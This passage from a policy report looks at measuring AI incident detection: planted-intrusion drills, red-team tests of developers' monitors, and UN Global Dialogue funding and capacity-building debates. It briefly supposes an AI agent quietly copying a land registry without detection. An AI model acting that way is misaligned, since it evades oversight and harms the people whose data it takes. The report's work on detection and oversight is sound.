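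| Developers' searches of their own records | Days from event to first record; share of staged incidents found | A duty to report needs a duty to detect |

Unannounced drills would measure missed events, which the 7-1-7 data leave out. If testers plant 20 intrusions and the ministry notices six, its detection rate is 30% and the 14 it missed are known. An outside team could test an AI developer the same way, by staging misbehaviour and counting how much of it the company's monitors find.

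If a ministry detects six of 20 planted intrusions, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 12% to 54%, so a ranking of countries based on only 20 drills each would be mostly noise. Drills also test only what the testers thought of, and officials may hear about them beforehand. But a ministry that misses 14 intrusions has a specific list of things to fix, which a score of 60% on a form does not provide.

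Averaging these measures, as SPAR does, would be a mistake, because a country with excellent analysts will still hear about incidents late if nobody reads the reports it receives.

Abraham and colleagues want governments to support independent incident databases as a check on what companies report. That seems worth copying here, because every measure in the table except the drills depends on records that somebody has an interest in making look better.

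### What governments have agreed on capacity building

Governments agree that poorer states need help but have agreed on very little that would help those states detect incidents. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a UN advisory body, found that 118 countries took part in none of the international AI governance efforts it sampled, while seven took part in all of them. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant to correct this. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

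The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the session's chairs saw agreement that countries need capacity and not just access to AI. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* mentions that developing countries need help with incident reporting. One panellist there, Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed divides in AI. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first in written submissions before the session, while most other groups put safety first. Detection capacity is part of both, so the two sides might find it easier to agree on, or each might expect the other to pay for it.

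Funding is further behind. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General called for a global fund of US$3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). His speech, printed in the Daily Tribune (2026), lists the fund's purposes as skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". The list doesn't include detection, though skills training could cover it. Ten regional centres would cost about a twentieth of the US$3 billion target each year.

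The financing options are all voluntary. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes bonds, debt forgiveness, donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, and results-based grants. These grants could work well if drills measured the results, but if governments graded themselves, they would be rewarded for overrating their capacity. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, asked for both financing and measurable progress. Finlay's proposed trust fund is narrower and would pay for poorer countries to attend the meetings.

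The institutes' network has concentrated on testing. In July 2026 it completed its first best practice guide, which covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, compare results and keep logs. The network plans to focus on AI agents next, but UK AISI's account of the meeting includes no commitment by members to share incidents or to help states outside the network.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents from reputable news media. A government with no budget can use the monitor, but it is unlikely to include an AI agent that quietly copies a land registry unless somebody else detects the agent first. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe AI, but it is too new to judge.

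The Global Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. NYU CIC's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the next chairs to seek common understandings on priorities, and warns that countries in a forum open to all find it hard to agree on more than the minimum. Costa Rica wants countries to develop compatible incident reporting before the meeting, according to a UN transcript. Governments could probably agree on a common reporting form by May with little effort, but the form won't help a ministry that has nobody reading its logs.
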